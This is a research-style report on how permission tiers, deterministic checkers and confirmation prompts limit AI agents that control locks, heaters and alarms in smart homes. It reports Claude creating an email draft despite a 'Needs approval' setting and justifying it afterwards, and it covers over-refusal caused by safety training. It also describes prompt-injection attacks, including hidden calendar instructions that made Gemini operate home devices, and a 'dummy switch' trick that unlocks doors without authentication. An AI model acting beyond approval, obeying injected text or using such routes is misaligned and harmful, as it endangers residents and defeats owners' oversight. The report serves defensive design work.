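| Unlock the front door | Burglary or assault | No | Seconds | Confirm on a trusted device | Barred if the agent can supply the approval itself |
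| Disarm the alarm | Unnoticed burglary | No | Minutes | Confirm on a trusted device | Barred while residents are asleep |

Confirmation is useful only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. An owner at the office knows whether a plumber is due, so their approval is a reasonable basis for unlocking the door. But they can't see a towel hanging over a heater, so their approval adds little protection. This is why the table requires somebody in the room to turn on a heater.

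A platform has more reason to ban an action outright when it can't check that the user confirmed it, as when the agent's own app handles the confirmation prompt. Because Google bans unlocking, it doesn't have to rely on that prompt.

Waiting for confirmation can also cause damage. If a burst pipe releases 30 litres a minute and the owner takes ten minutes to answer, 300 litres reach the floor. A confirmation rule therefore needs to specify what happens when nobody answers. For a leak in a house without sprinklers, the platform could close the valve if nobody objects within a minute. If nobody answers a request to unlock a door, the door should stay locked.

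Physical access matters most when a command affects someone other than the person giving it. A parent who turns down the heating by mistake causes little harm if the children can turn it up at the wall. If the only control is in the parent's app, the same command should be in a stricter tier.

A permission tier that depends on context is only as reliable as the information used to set it. An agent could start a robot vacuum to make an empty home appear occupied, as the attacker did in the IoTSafe tests. Its next command could then fall under a more permissive tier. Platforms should therefore detect presence with something the agent can't operate, such as a button beside the heater.

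### Schemes from developers and researchers

Home Assistant users and other developers have proposed their own permission tiers. *Mesa-core*, a software library from the developer sfox38, checks an agent's proposed action and returns a decision. It gives each Home Assistant entity one of four modes: act freely, ask first, read-only or never. By default, an agent may act freely on lights, may not operate locks or alarm panels, and must ask before acting on anything else.

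Owners can also set rules for a room or a whole category of device, as well as narrower limits, such as a maximum speaker volume after 10 p.m. If rules conflict, the most restrictive one applies. Mesa-core blocks anything it can't verify. The library determines whether an action is allowed but doesn't control devices itself, so it protects a home only if the software between the agent and Home Assistant checks every action with it.

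The read-only mode is a useful addition to the usual three tiers because it lets an agent report that a door is unlocked without being able to operate the lock. But a single mode for an oven covers both turning it on and turning it off. Under "ask first", an agent that found an oven left on would have to wait for approval before turning it off, unless the owner had added a more specific rule.

In the developer's own test, a server using Mesa-core blocked every action on off-limits devices, while servers without it blocked 10–16%. This is evidence that the library enforces its rules, but it doesn't show whether owners put the right devices off limits or how many prompts they would receive about fans and televisions.

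In *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), Windley proposes writing an agent's limits in Cedar, a language for access rules. Software checks each command against the rules before the agent can carry it out, and refuses anything that no rule permits. His example rules let the agent control lights and climate, but forbid it from unlocking doors, opening the garage or disarming alarms. One rule lets the agent set the bedroom temperature only when somebody is home between 6 p.m. and midnight. Another prevents it from disabling automations or changing a lock's default behaviour, since such changes would outlast the task.

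Windley had not yet connected the agent, the rules and Home Assistant, and his garage rule shows why such rules need testing. It forbids a command called "garage.open_door", but Home Assistant opens garage doors with "cover.open_cover", so the ban would never match the real command. The door would stay shut anyway, because no other rule permits opening it. In a system that allowed everything not forbidden, the same naming error would let the agent open the garage.

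Mesa-core would ask before raising a portable heater's temperature. Windley's rules would let the agent raise it without asking if the owner had grouped the heater with the other climate devices, even though a portable heater carries a much greater fire risk than a wall thermostat. Grading by category is quick to set up, but it can hide such differences in risk.

groupthink-dev's *Google Home / Nest MCP Server* starts from a stricter default. The owner must enable device commands before an agent can send any, and destructive operations require two confirmations. The second confirmation can catch a slip of the finger, but it adds little if the same person approves both without new information.

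Some research systems restrict what the model can propose. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* describes Trail, which makes the model choose from the rooms, devices and operations recorded for the home, and declines uncertain instructions. This prevents commands to devices that don't exist, but the model can still make a bad choice among real ones, because "unlock the back door" is a valid combination of device and operation.

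### Routines and combinations

The main objection to grading each action separately is that an agent can still cause harm through a series of permitted actions, or by starting a routine that includes a forbidden one. Suppose an owner's "good morning" routine turns on the lights and unlocks the back door for a dog walker. If the platform checks only whether the agent may start routines, a hijacked agent can unlock that door at 3 a.m.

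Google applies Gemini's limits inside routines, so when Gemini starts a routine, it skips any action it doesn't support. This prevents a routine from bypassing those limits but can leave it half finished. If a "leaving home" routine closes the garage and turns off the lights, and Gemini skips the garage, the owner may see the dark windows and assume that everything worked. The agent should report any actions it skipped.

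Home Assistant's exposure rule is weaker for scripts, which are saved series of actions. An owner can expose a script that controls devices the owner has not exposed. Anyone setting up an agent should therefore give each script the tier of its riskiest action. Google's "Ask Google" action presents a similar problem, because it lets an automation issue a custom voice command. The action's type shows only that it is a voice command, so the platform also has to check what the command does.

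Indirect triggers are harder to detect because the final command doesn't come from the agent. If an agent switches the home from "away" to "home" mode, which seems harmless, one of the owner's old rules might then unlock the door. A run-time check like IoTGuard's could trace the unlock command back to the agent's action and apply the agent's limits to it. Mesa-core instead lets owners record an action's side effects on other automations, which works only for effects they already know about.

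Tiers for single actions still help against such chains. If the platform applies the agent's ban at the final step, however the command got there, a series of permitted steps cannot end in a barred action. Home MCP's rate limits help less, because the "home" mode example needs only one command from the agent.

This section does not cover harm from actions that are all permitted. Interlocks prevent some of this harm. For example, two 1,500-watt heaters on the same 120-volt circuit draw 25 amps, and a 15-amp circuit breaker will cut power to both, even if each "on" command was acceptable on its own.

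No interlock stops an agent from revealing when a house is empty. Windley points out that information about a home becomes more dangerous as it gets more specific, from "Kitchen lights are on" to "No one is home and the alarm is disarmed". A hijacked agent could collect such details from the cameras and event history that Home MCP lets it read, then send them to a burglar without operating any device. Cameras and presence records therefore need their own permission tier, even for an agent that can only read.

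## Enforcing limits on AI agents and testing the result

A permission tier protects a home only if something blocks the commands that exceed it. Developers can write a limit into the agent's instructions, check each command before it reaches the platform, or build the limit into the platform or the device.

### Three places to put a limit

Suppose an owner never wants a portable heater to start in an empty house. If the developer puts that rule in the agent's instructions, an attacker can use a prompt injection on a web page to claim that the owner has changed it. The model may then follow the injected text instead of the original rule.

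A checker is a separate program that receives the command after the model decides to send it. It never reads the web page. It looks up whether anybody is home and blocks the command if nobody is, whatever led the model to send it. IoTGuard does much the same for ordinary automations. A platform that gives the agent no access to the heater, or a heater that starts only when someone presses its button, also works whatever led the model to send the command.

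*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* tested seven open models on 400 harmful requests, each at the start of a conversation, with and without an instruction to put safety first and refuse anything harmful. The instruction improved every model. The share of requests handled safely rose from 23.6% to 60.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 82.9% to 89.6% for the larger Gemma 4 model. With the instruction, that Gemma model was the best of the seven, but it still failed on about one request in ten. These requests came from the user and not from hidden text, but in both cases a limit that exists only in the instructions depends on the model's judgement.

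*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* describes agents limited at the platform level. They reached Home Assistant with a temporary access token that the owner could revoke, and they had no tools for the operating system or network settings. When the researchers asked for information from that restricted area, an agent tried the tools it had and failed. But the researchers had chosen not to use Home Assistant's narrower interface, which covers only exposed devices, because they found it too limited. An owner who made the same choice would lose the safeguard of restricting agents to exposed devices.

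### The Gemini calendar demonstration

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in calendar invitations to mislead Google's Gemini. When a user later asked Gemini about their calendar, it read the invitation and followed the instructions. In the home demonstrations, it switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler without the user's request. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk.

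The researchers told Google before publishing. Google added confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers rated the risk that remains with protections like these as very low to medium.

For home devices, the confirmation rule is probably the most important of these changes. A classifier is a model and can miss an attack, whereas the confirmation rule applies even when an attack goes undetected. The rule still depends on a person reading the confirmation prompt. Google's original limits for Gemini allowed heating, so a misled model could operate a boiler without breaking any platform rule.

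### One heater rule, step by step

A deterministic checker always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Take the rule "deny 'heater on' if nobody is home or the run time exceeds 60 minutes". The check has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as "bathroom heater on, 45 minutes".
2. The checker intercepts the call and reads the device, the action and the run time from its fields.
3. It looks up whether anybody is home, using a source that the agent cannot change.
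4. It applies the rule.
5. It passes the call to the platform, or blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

In logical notation, the rule is:

deny = (nobody home) ∨ (run time > 60)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so either condition is enough to block the call. The rule looks complete, but it doesn't cover missing information. Presence can be "home", "away" or "unknown", and the run time can be up to 60 minutes, longer, or absent from the call. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The rule as written denies five and allows four:

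| Presence | Run time | Rule as written | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Up to 60 minutes | Allow | Allow |
| Home | Not given | Allow | Deny |
| Unknown | Up to 60 minutes | Allow | Deny |
| Unknown | Not given | Allow | Deny |
| Home or unknown | Over 60 minutes | Deny | Deny |
| Away | Any | Deny | Deny |

The stricter rule allows the call only if somebody is known to be home and the run time is known to be 60 minutes or less. A flat battery in the presence sensor then keeps the heater off instead of letting it start in an empty house.

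Some gaps remain. Unless the checker adds up the run times of repeated commands, an agent could run the heater for hours in 60-minute steps. If everyone leaves after ten minutes, the condition for the original approval no longer holds, and the checker or the platform has to turn the heater off. If the heater's interface counts in hours, a run time of "2" passes the 60-minute test but heats the room for two hours. Someone asleep upstairs also counts as "home" but can't check the heater.

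The checker also has to cover every route to the heater, including any smart plug that powers it.

### AC4A and ActGov

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a checker that compares each call an agent makes with the permissions the user has granted. A permission combines a resource, such as the June events in a calendar, with an action, such as reading. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, so permission for a whole year covers every month in it. The application also supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A subtracts the granted permissions from the required ones and allows the call only if nothing remains.

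A home platform could build such a tree from the house, its rooms and their devices. If an agent with permission for only the bedroom heater tried to turn off every heater upstairs in one call, AC4A would block the whole call because the permission doesn't cover the bathroom heater. Applications define their own actions, so "lock" and "unlock" could be separate permissions, which SmartThings and Matter don't offer. But a permission can't include a condition such as "somebody is home", so the platform would have to withdraw the heater permission whenever the last person left.

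AC4A relies on the application to describe its calls correctly. For a call that nobody has described, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring very broad permissions, which blocks most agents. But for agents that use a web browser, any part of a page that no rule covers stays available by default. If a manufacturer added a "boost heating" button to its website, such an agent could press it until somebody updated the rules.

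The user can also choose what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the missing permission or look for a way to do without it, or a language model can draft the permission for the user to approve. In the most permissive mode, called YOLO, the language model grants the permission itself. The paper describes this mode as "not secure at all" apart from the record it keeps. A deterministic check gives little protection if an attacker can mislead a model that can change the permissions.

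The case studies for AC4A were a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. They show that the mechanism can block calls, but not how it would work in a house with dozens of devices.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that takes more of the context into account. It converts each call and its circumstances into a fixed set of records, such as whether the user's task permits this tool and whether a value came from the user or from an outside source. Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. Software computes some of the records directly, and a language model fills in others by choosing from a short list of values. An attacker might therefore still cause a wrong entry, for example by making an address in an email look like one the user supplied, but could not change the rule that uses it. The heater rule doesn't need the language model because it uses only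 a sensor reading and a number.

Before anyone uses the rules, a program called a solver searches every possible combination of records for any that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. For example, the requirement might be that the heater can run only if someone is known to be home and the run is known to be short. The solver would then find the three combinations with missing information that the heater rule, as first written, allows.

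The researchers tested ActGov with four models on simulated tasks such as email and banking. On AgentDyn, the harder of the two test sets, 3.6–11.1% of attacks using hidden instructions succeeded without a defence, compared with 0.4–0.7% with ActGov, or one or two attacks out of 280. On AgentDojo, the easier set, the success rate fell from 3.1–6.9% to zero. This is good evidence that a checker can stop misled models, though none of the reported tests involved home devices.

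### Research systems and commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let individual users set limits for their agents. Twelve enforced those limits deterministically, either with fixed code or by asking the user each time. The review excludes AC4A from the twelve because applications supply its checking functions and could use AI in them.

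Twelve systems tried to reduce users' work, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language, and eleven expressed their rules in a formal notation. None fully combined low user effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. No one had proved that the enforcement code was correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which a household needs when a babysitter leaves or a lodger moves in. Only one considered malicious users, although a former partner with a working account is a realistic threat in a home.

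Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most relied on frequent permission prompts. Otherwise, a language model usually decided what to allow, and the user often received little information.

In the clearest example, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The call record showed that the app had not required approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. An owner who chose "Needs approval" for a heater might therefore expect a prompt that never appears, which is a strong reason to enforce the limit in the platform as well.

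The other products differed widely. ChatGPT's chat mode required users to approve every action covered by a permission and did not let them approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool at once, so a user could not exempt the front door from automatic review while keeping it on for the lamps. Claude Cowork did not let users withdraw access to a folder during a session, and old sessions kept their access when reopened.

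These products change quickly, and the researchers could observe their behaviour but not their code. The gap they found still matters for homes because an agent that reaches a home platform through MCP keeps its own app's approval settings.

### Wrong actions

An agent can turn on the wrong heater even when no one is attacking it. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models for this kind of mistake in a simulated home based on Matter, with 17 types of device. Temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as the devices run. Half of the 600 episodes contain requests that the agent can fulfil, and half contain requests that it can't, such as operating a device that doesn't exist.

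*SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, the largest with 135 devices, and covers 13 models. For commands that change devices, it also checks that the agent left all the other devices alone. The table shows success rates on feasible requests in SimuHome, and in SMH-Bench for agents that had to look up the home's state with tools:

| Test | Model | Simple direct commands | Scheduling or automation |
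|---|---|---|---|
| SimuHome | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 34–50% |
| SimuHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 44–60% |
| SimuHome | GPT-5.1 | 86% | 56–72% |
| SMH-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 49% |
| SMH-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 69% |
| SMH-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 64% |

The tasks differ, so the figures are comparable only within each test. In both tests, scheduling was much harder than direct commands. In SimuHome, this is partly because agents get less feedback when scheduling. A direct command that fails returns an error, and in more than 40% of the successful direct-control episodes for the models examined, the agent recovered from at least one invalid call. The scheduling tool confirms only that it has stored the commands, so the agent receives no error if one fails later.

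That makes a scheduled "heater off" a poor safeguard. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of the failed schedules that depended on another device finishing, and none of those that coordinated several devices. When the system reported the failure immediately, GPT-4.1 repaired 55–67% across the scheduling tasks. A platform could give agents this feedback by checking the device at the scheduled time and reporting any mismatch.

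Agents also make more mistakes in larger homes. With a summary of the whole home provided in advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate in SMH-Bench was 95.3% in simple homes and 83.8% in the most complex one. An agent that performs well in a demonstration flat may therefore do worse in a large family house.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* tested six models on 250 multi-device requests that mixed valid and invalid instructions. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of issued commands that were correct with the share of required commands that the agent issued. A Grok 4 model with optimised instructions scored highest, at 89.9%, while Gemma 2 27B scored 34.3% without optimisation.

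F1 is a better measure for controlling lamps than locks because it counts every unwanted command the same. Suppose a request needs five commands, and the agent issues all five plus an unwanted "unlock". Five of its six commands are correct and it missed none, so its F1 is 91%. That is above the best average in the test, even though the extra command is the one that matters for safety.

The same researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 50 tests of how models respond to failures such as power cuts, cloud outages and conflicting sensors, and checked each one themselves. The published scores cover 25 of these tests and range from 33.2% to 48.6%. The paper favours agents that reason and act in a loop for these tasks, but with so few tests, the margins of error overlap for nearly every model. The ranking is less informative than the low scores, which suggest that owners should not rely on these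 models to handle an emergency.

### Unsafe actions

Most wrong actions are harmless, but neither SimuHome nor SMH-Bench scores safety separately in its main results. A lamp left on and an oven left on both count as failures, with no distinction between them. In one SimuHome example, a user asked for a warmer kitchen using a heat pump that didn't exist, and GPT-4.1 turned to the living room heat pump instead. With a portable heater, the same mistake could start a fire in a room nobody had checked.

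*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. A smart home is one of its 16 simulated settings and accounts for 25 of the 400 requests. The agent has tools to operate devices, set schedules, view cameras and unlock a door. Some requests involve carbon monoxide detectors or tenants, and others involve tampering with a neighbour's devices. The published results combine all the settings, so they don't show whether agents were safer with home devices than with, say, bank accounts.

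Seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each received the harmful request either at the start of a conversation or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Depending on the model, they acted safely in 5.7–82.9% of cases when the request came first and 57.8–91.8% when it came after 20 tasks, and every model improved. The researchers call this difference the cold-start safety gap and recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before people use it.

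The gap could matter more in homes than in offices, because each voice command may start a new conversation. An agent could do its practice tasks in a simulated home to avoid operating real devices. But after 20 tasks, the best model still acted unsafely in about 8% of cases, so practice can't replace a checker or a platform limit.

### Needless refusals

A checker that blocked every action would stop all attacks but also prevent the agent from doing any work, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. On AgentDyn with no attack, ActGov did not change one model's success rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, the success rates of all four models fell by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

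The loss was far greater when the rules came from a different set of tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. A home platform would therefore need rules developed for its own devices, and would have to revise them when the owner adds a new kind of device.

Teaching a model to refuse has a similar drawback. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* reports that the smaller Llama model refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks after being shown 20 examples of refused harmful requests, up from none. Retraining the smallest Qwen model on safety examples raised its safe responses at the start of a conversation from 44.1% to 91.4%, but its success on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%, largely because it stopped calling tools.

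A needless refusal wastes time in an office but can be dangerous in a home, for example if it leaves a water valve open during a leak. The heater rule avoids this danger by restricting only "on" commands, so "off" commands go through even when the presence sensor isn't working. For the same reason, tests of home agents should count a refused "heater off" separately from a refused "play music".

### Real appliances, households and long periods

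The newest models in these tests, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available as of December 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, particularly in scheduling, where the models with extended reasoning did best in SimuHome. Response times may also have changed. GPT-5.1 averaged 79 seconds on a direct command, which is too slow for turning on a light.

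None of the tests put an agent in charge of a real oven, heater or lock, and better models would not fix that gap. The live set-up in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* combined dummy devices with real ones such as a light, but the researchers deliberately left out anything critical. Simulated devices follow their specifications, so testing on them doesn't show what happens when a real relay sticks or a real door fails to close.

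The tests also didn't involve real families living with the agents. Researchers and language models wrote the requests, so the tests don't include two people who disagree about the heating, a child who copies a parent's command, or a guest who has never heard of the agent. Each task ends within minutes or simulated hours, so the tests also miss what happens over a year, as owners add devices, permissions accumulate and rare mistakes become more likely to occur.

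A test of a few hundred tasks could easily miss dangerous mistakes that could happen several times a year in a home. If a household gives an agent 20 direct commands a day and the agent gets 94% right, it makes about 440 mistakes a year. If one mistake in 100 is dangerous, that is four or five dangerous mistakes a year. The 20 commands a day and the one in 100 are assumptions, and nobody has measured either in homes with agents.

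Researchers could separately count wrong commands, unsafe commands and needless refusals without risking a fire. They could run an agent in real homes for several months with its commands to heaters, ovens and locks disconnected, while a checker recorded which commands it would have allowed and residents marked the decisions that were wrong. This would not test how the appliances respond.

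## Whether people read prompts and leave safety limits in place

Confirmation prompts, smoke alarms and cut-outs protect a home only if people read the prompts before answering and leave the alarms and cut-outs enabled. Most research on prompts covers phones and computers, and nearly all research on agents covers coding and office tasks.

### Permission screens and browser warnings

In 2011, Android phones showed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

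However, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could warn others through app reviews. That doesn't work for an agent's request to unlock a door, because often only one person sees the request.

People pay more attention to some other warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded over 25 million browser warnings during normal use. Users continued past a tenth of the warnings about malicious sites in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. For warnings about a site's encryption, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. When Google later redesigned Chrome's encryption warning to make the safe choice stand out, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

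People also pay less attention to a prompt that appears often, an effect called habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured it with brain scans. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for five days with brain scans and eye tracking, and found that attention recovered only partly between days.

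People can recognise a familiar prompt at a glance and still answer correctly, so lower brain activity does not prove that they will decide badly. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a field experiment.

An agent's permission prompts are harder to judge than Android's. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the Android studies covered prompts for access to protected resources, while a coding agent can ask about commands it chooses as it works.

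### Why a high approval rate can mislead

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

A perfectly careful user could have an even higher approval rate. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous and the user rejects only that one, they approve 99.95%. We can't infer inattention from an approval rate unless we also know how many requests deserved approval. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they clearly read some of what it shows them. But users have more to disagree with in a plan than in a single routine command.

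A better test is to plant a request that everyone should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, swapping one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, although they come from a company promoting an alternative to prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone approving an unlock command at home. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition.

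Another sign of inattention is that reviewers put in less effort as they approve more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

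Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by planting faults in the code or counting defects found later.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision can work when the agent's actions appear on a screen in front of the user, but it works less well when an agent unlocks the back door while the owner is upstairs.

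### Experiments on supervising agents

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should show. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

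The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
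| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them cause to look for problems. A household that sees one dangerous request in thousands will probably do worse than the volunteers.

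*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action, a second saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action.

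| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw actions flagged by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Some unrequested actions may have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But people in the third group also more often approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, which could tell a burglar that the house was empty.

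People can also miss that an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident about recognising the risks of AI. An owner who relies on an agent's explanation of why it needs to open the garage could be misled in the same way.

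### How people disable safeguards

Many users of coding agents turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. The reports show two ways that approval fails, but not how common these failures are among all users.

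People disable physical safety devices too. In the early 1990s, a survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that about a fifth of households with smoke alarms had none that worked. Dead, missing or disconnected batteries were a major cause. People disconnected alarms on purpose, often because cooking kept setting them off, though a dead battery may only mean that somebody forgot to replace it.

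A later randomised trial in King County, Washington, shows how much false alarms matter. Researchers installed one of two types of new smoke alarm in each of 761 households. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms, which react more readily to cooking, no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric alarms. The most common reason for failure was a disconnected or missing battery. The trial is unusually good evidence for connected homes because it measured what people did with a real safety device over time.

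Workers disable safeguards for similar reasons. In 2006, the German federation of statutory accident insurers estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, and it linked about a quarter of accidents on such machines to this practice. Guards could slow the work or get in the way of setting up a machine or finding a fault. The estimates came from questionnaires, and factory workers have production targets that homeowners do not. Still, both the alarms and the guards show that people are more likely to disable a safeguard that repeatedly interferes with ordinary tasks.

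#### Dummy switches in Apple Home

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some Apple Home users have found a way around the rule that they must unlock their phone before Siri opens a door. MacCool49 (2022), in *Siri not working with HomeKit when phone is locked*, asked how to open a garage while driving without taking out the phone. Another user described naming a spare outlet "DoorLock" and creating an automation that unlocks the door when the outlet turns off. Saying "Turn DoorLock Off" then unlocks the door without authentication, because Siri treats it as a command to an outlet.

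Three years later, an owner who had heard of "Dummy Switches" asked for instructions on Apple's forum in the thread *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry*. Two threads cannot show how many people use this method or whether it still works.

A dummy switch is especially risky with an agent. An agent allowed to control outlets but not locks can still unlock the door by turning off the dummy switch "DoorLock", and a prompt that names only the outlet won't show that the door will unlock. Unlike replacement firmware, a dummy switch changes nothing in the lock, so inspecting the lock would not reveal it either.

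### When fewer prompts catch more

Suppose a household receives 40 prompts a day and one in 2,000 concerns a dangerous command. That makes 14,600 prompts a year, of which an average of 7.3 concern dangerous commands. Whether fewer prompts would help depends on how much more carefully people would read the remaining ones and on which ones are removed.

Anthropic's test provides rough figures for attention. Assume that people catch 17% of dangerous commands when prompts are very rare and 5% when they see 50 a day, with a straight line between the two:

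chance of catching a dangerous command = 17% − (0.24% × prompts per day)

At 40 prompts a day, the chance is 7.4%. Multiplying it by the number of dangerous commands that still produce a prompt gives the number caught:

| Prompts a day | Dangerous commands that still prompt | Chance of catching each | Caught per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.3 | 7.4% | 0.54 |
| 20, removed at random | 3.65 | 12.2% | 0.45 |
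| 10, only harmless prompts removed | 7.3 | 14.6% | 1.07 |
| 10, half the dangerous commands no longer prompt | 3.65 | 14.6% | 0.53 |

If half the prompts are removed at random, people catch slightly fewer dangerous commands, because their extra attention to the remaining prompts does not make up for the dangerous commands that now run without a prompt. Cutting the number of prompts to 10 by removing only harmless ones, such as those for lamps, doubles the number of dangerous commands caught. A cut to 10 helps only if the remaining prompts cover more than about 51% (7.4 ÷ 14.6) of the dangerous commands.

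These figures come from people reviewing computer commands in test sessions, and the calculation applies them to whole days at home. It also assumes that attention recovers fully overnight, but Vance and colleagues found that it doesn't. Someone might recognise "unlock the front door" as dangerous more easily than a line of code, but they might also have less time to check it.

Yan's experiment suggests that people don't always read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The model removed eight of the second group's 18 prompts, all for actions the task required, yet this group blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than people who saw all 18. Habituation may not have much effect until people have seen more than 18 prompts. If removing harmless prompts does not improve attention at all, it saves time but does not help people catch more dangerous commands.

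Even in the best case in the table, about six of the seven dangerous commands a year go uncaught. A platform rule or checker that automatically blocked half of the seven would stop 3.65 a year, over three times as many as are caught in the best case.

### Remedies and what researchers have tested

None of the five common proposals for making prompts work better appears to have had a published trial on working locks, heaters or ovens in people's homes.

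| Remedy | Evidence from computers or phones | Evidence from connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| State the physical effect | Fewer unsafe approvals on office tasks | Helped people choose smart-home apps in a laboratory |
| Vary the prompt's appearance | Brain-imaging and field experiments | None found |
| Delay the approval button | No test of a delay alone among these studies | None found |
| Make permission expire | No test of whether people decide better | Used in products such as Home Connect ovens |
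| Offer undo instead of asking | Used for coding agents | None found |

#### Stating the physical effect

The prompt "Turn on outlet 3?" gives the owner very little information. "Turn on the heater in the spare room for 45 minutes? Nobody is in the room" gives them a reason to refuse. For the dummy switch, the prompt should include the fact that turning off the outlet will unlock the front door.

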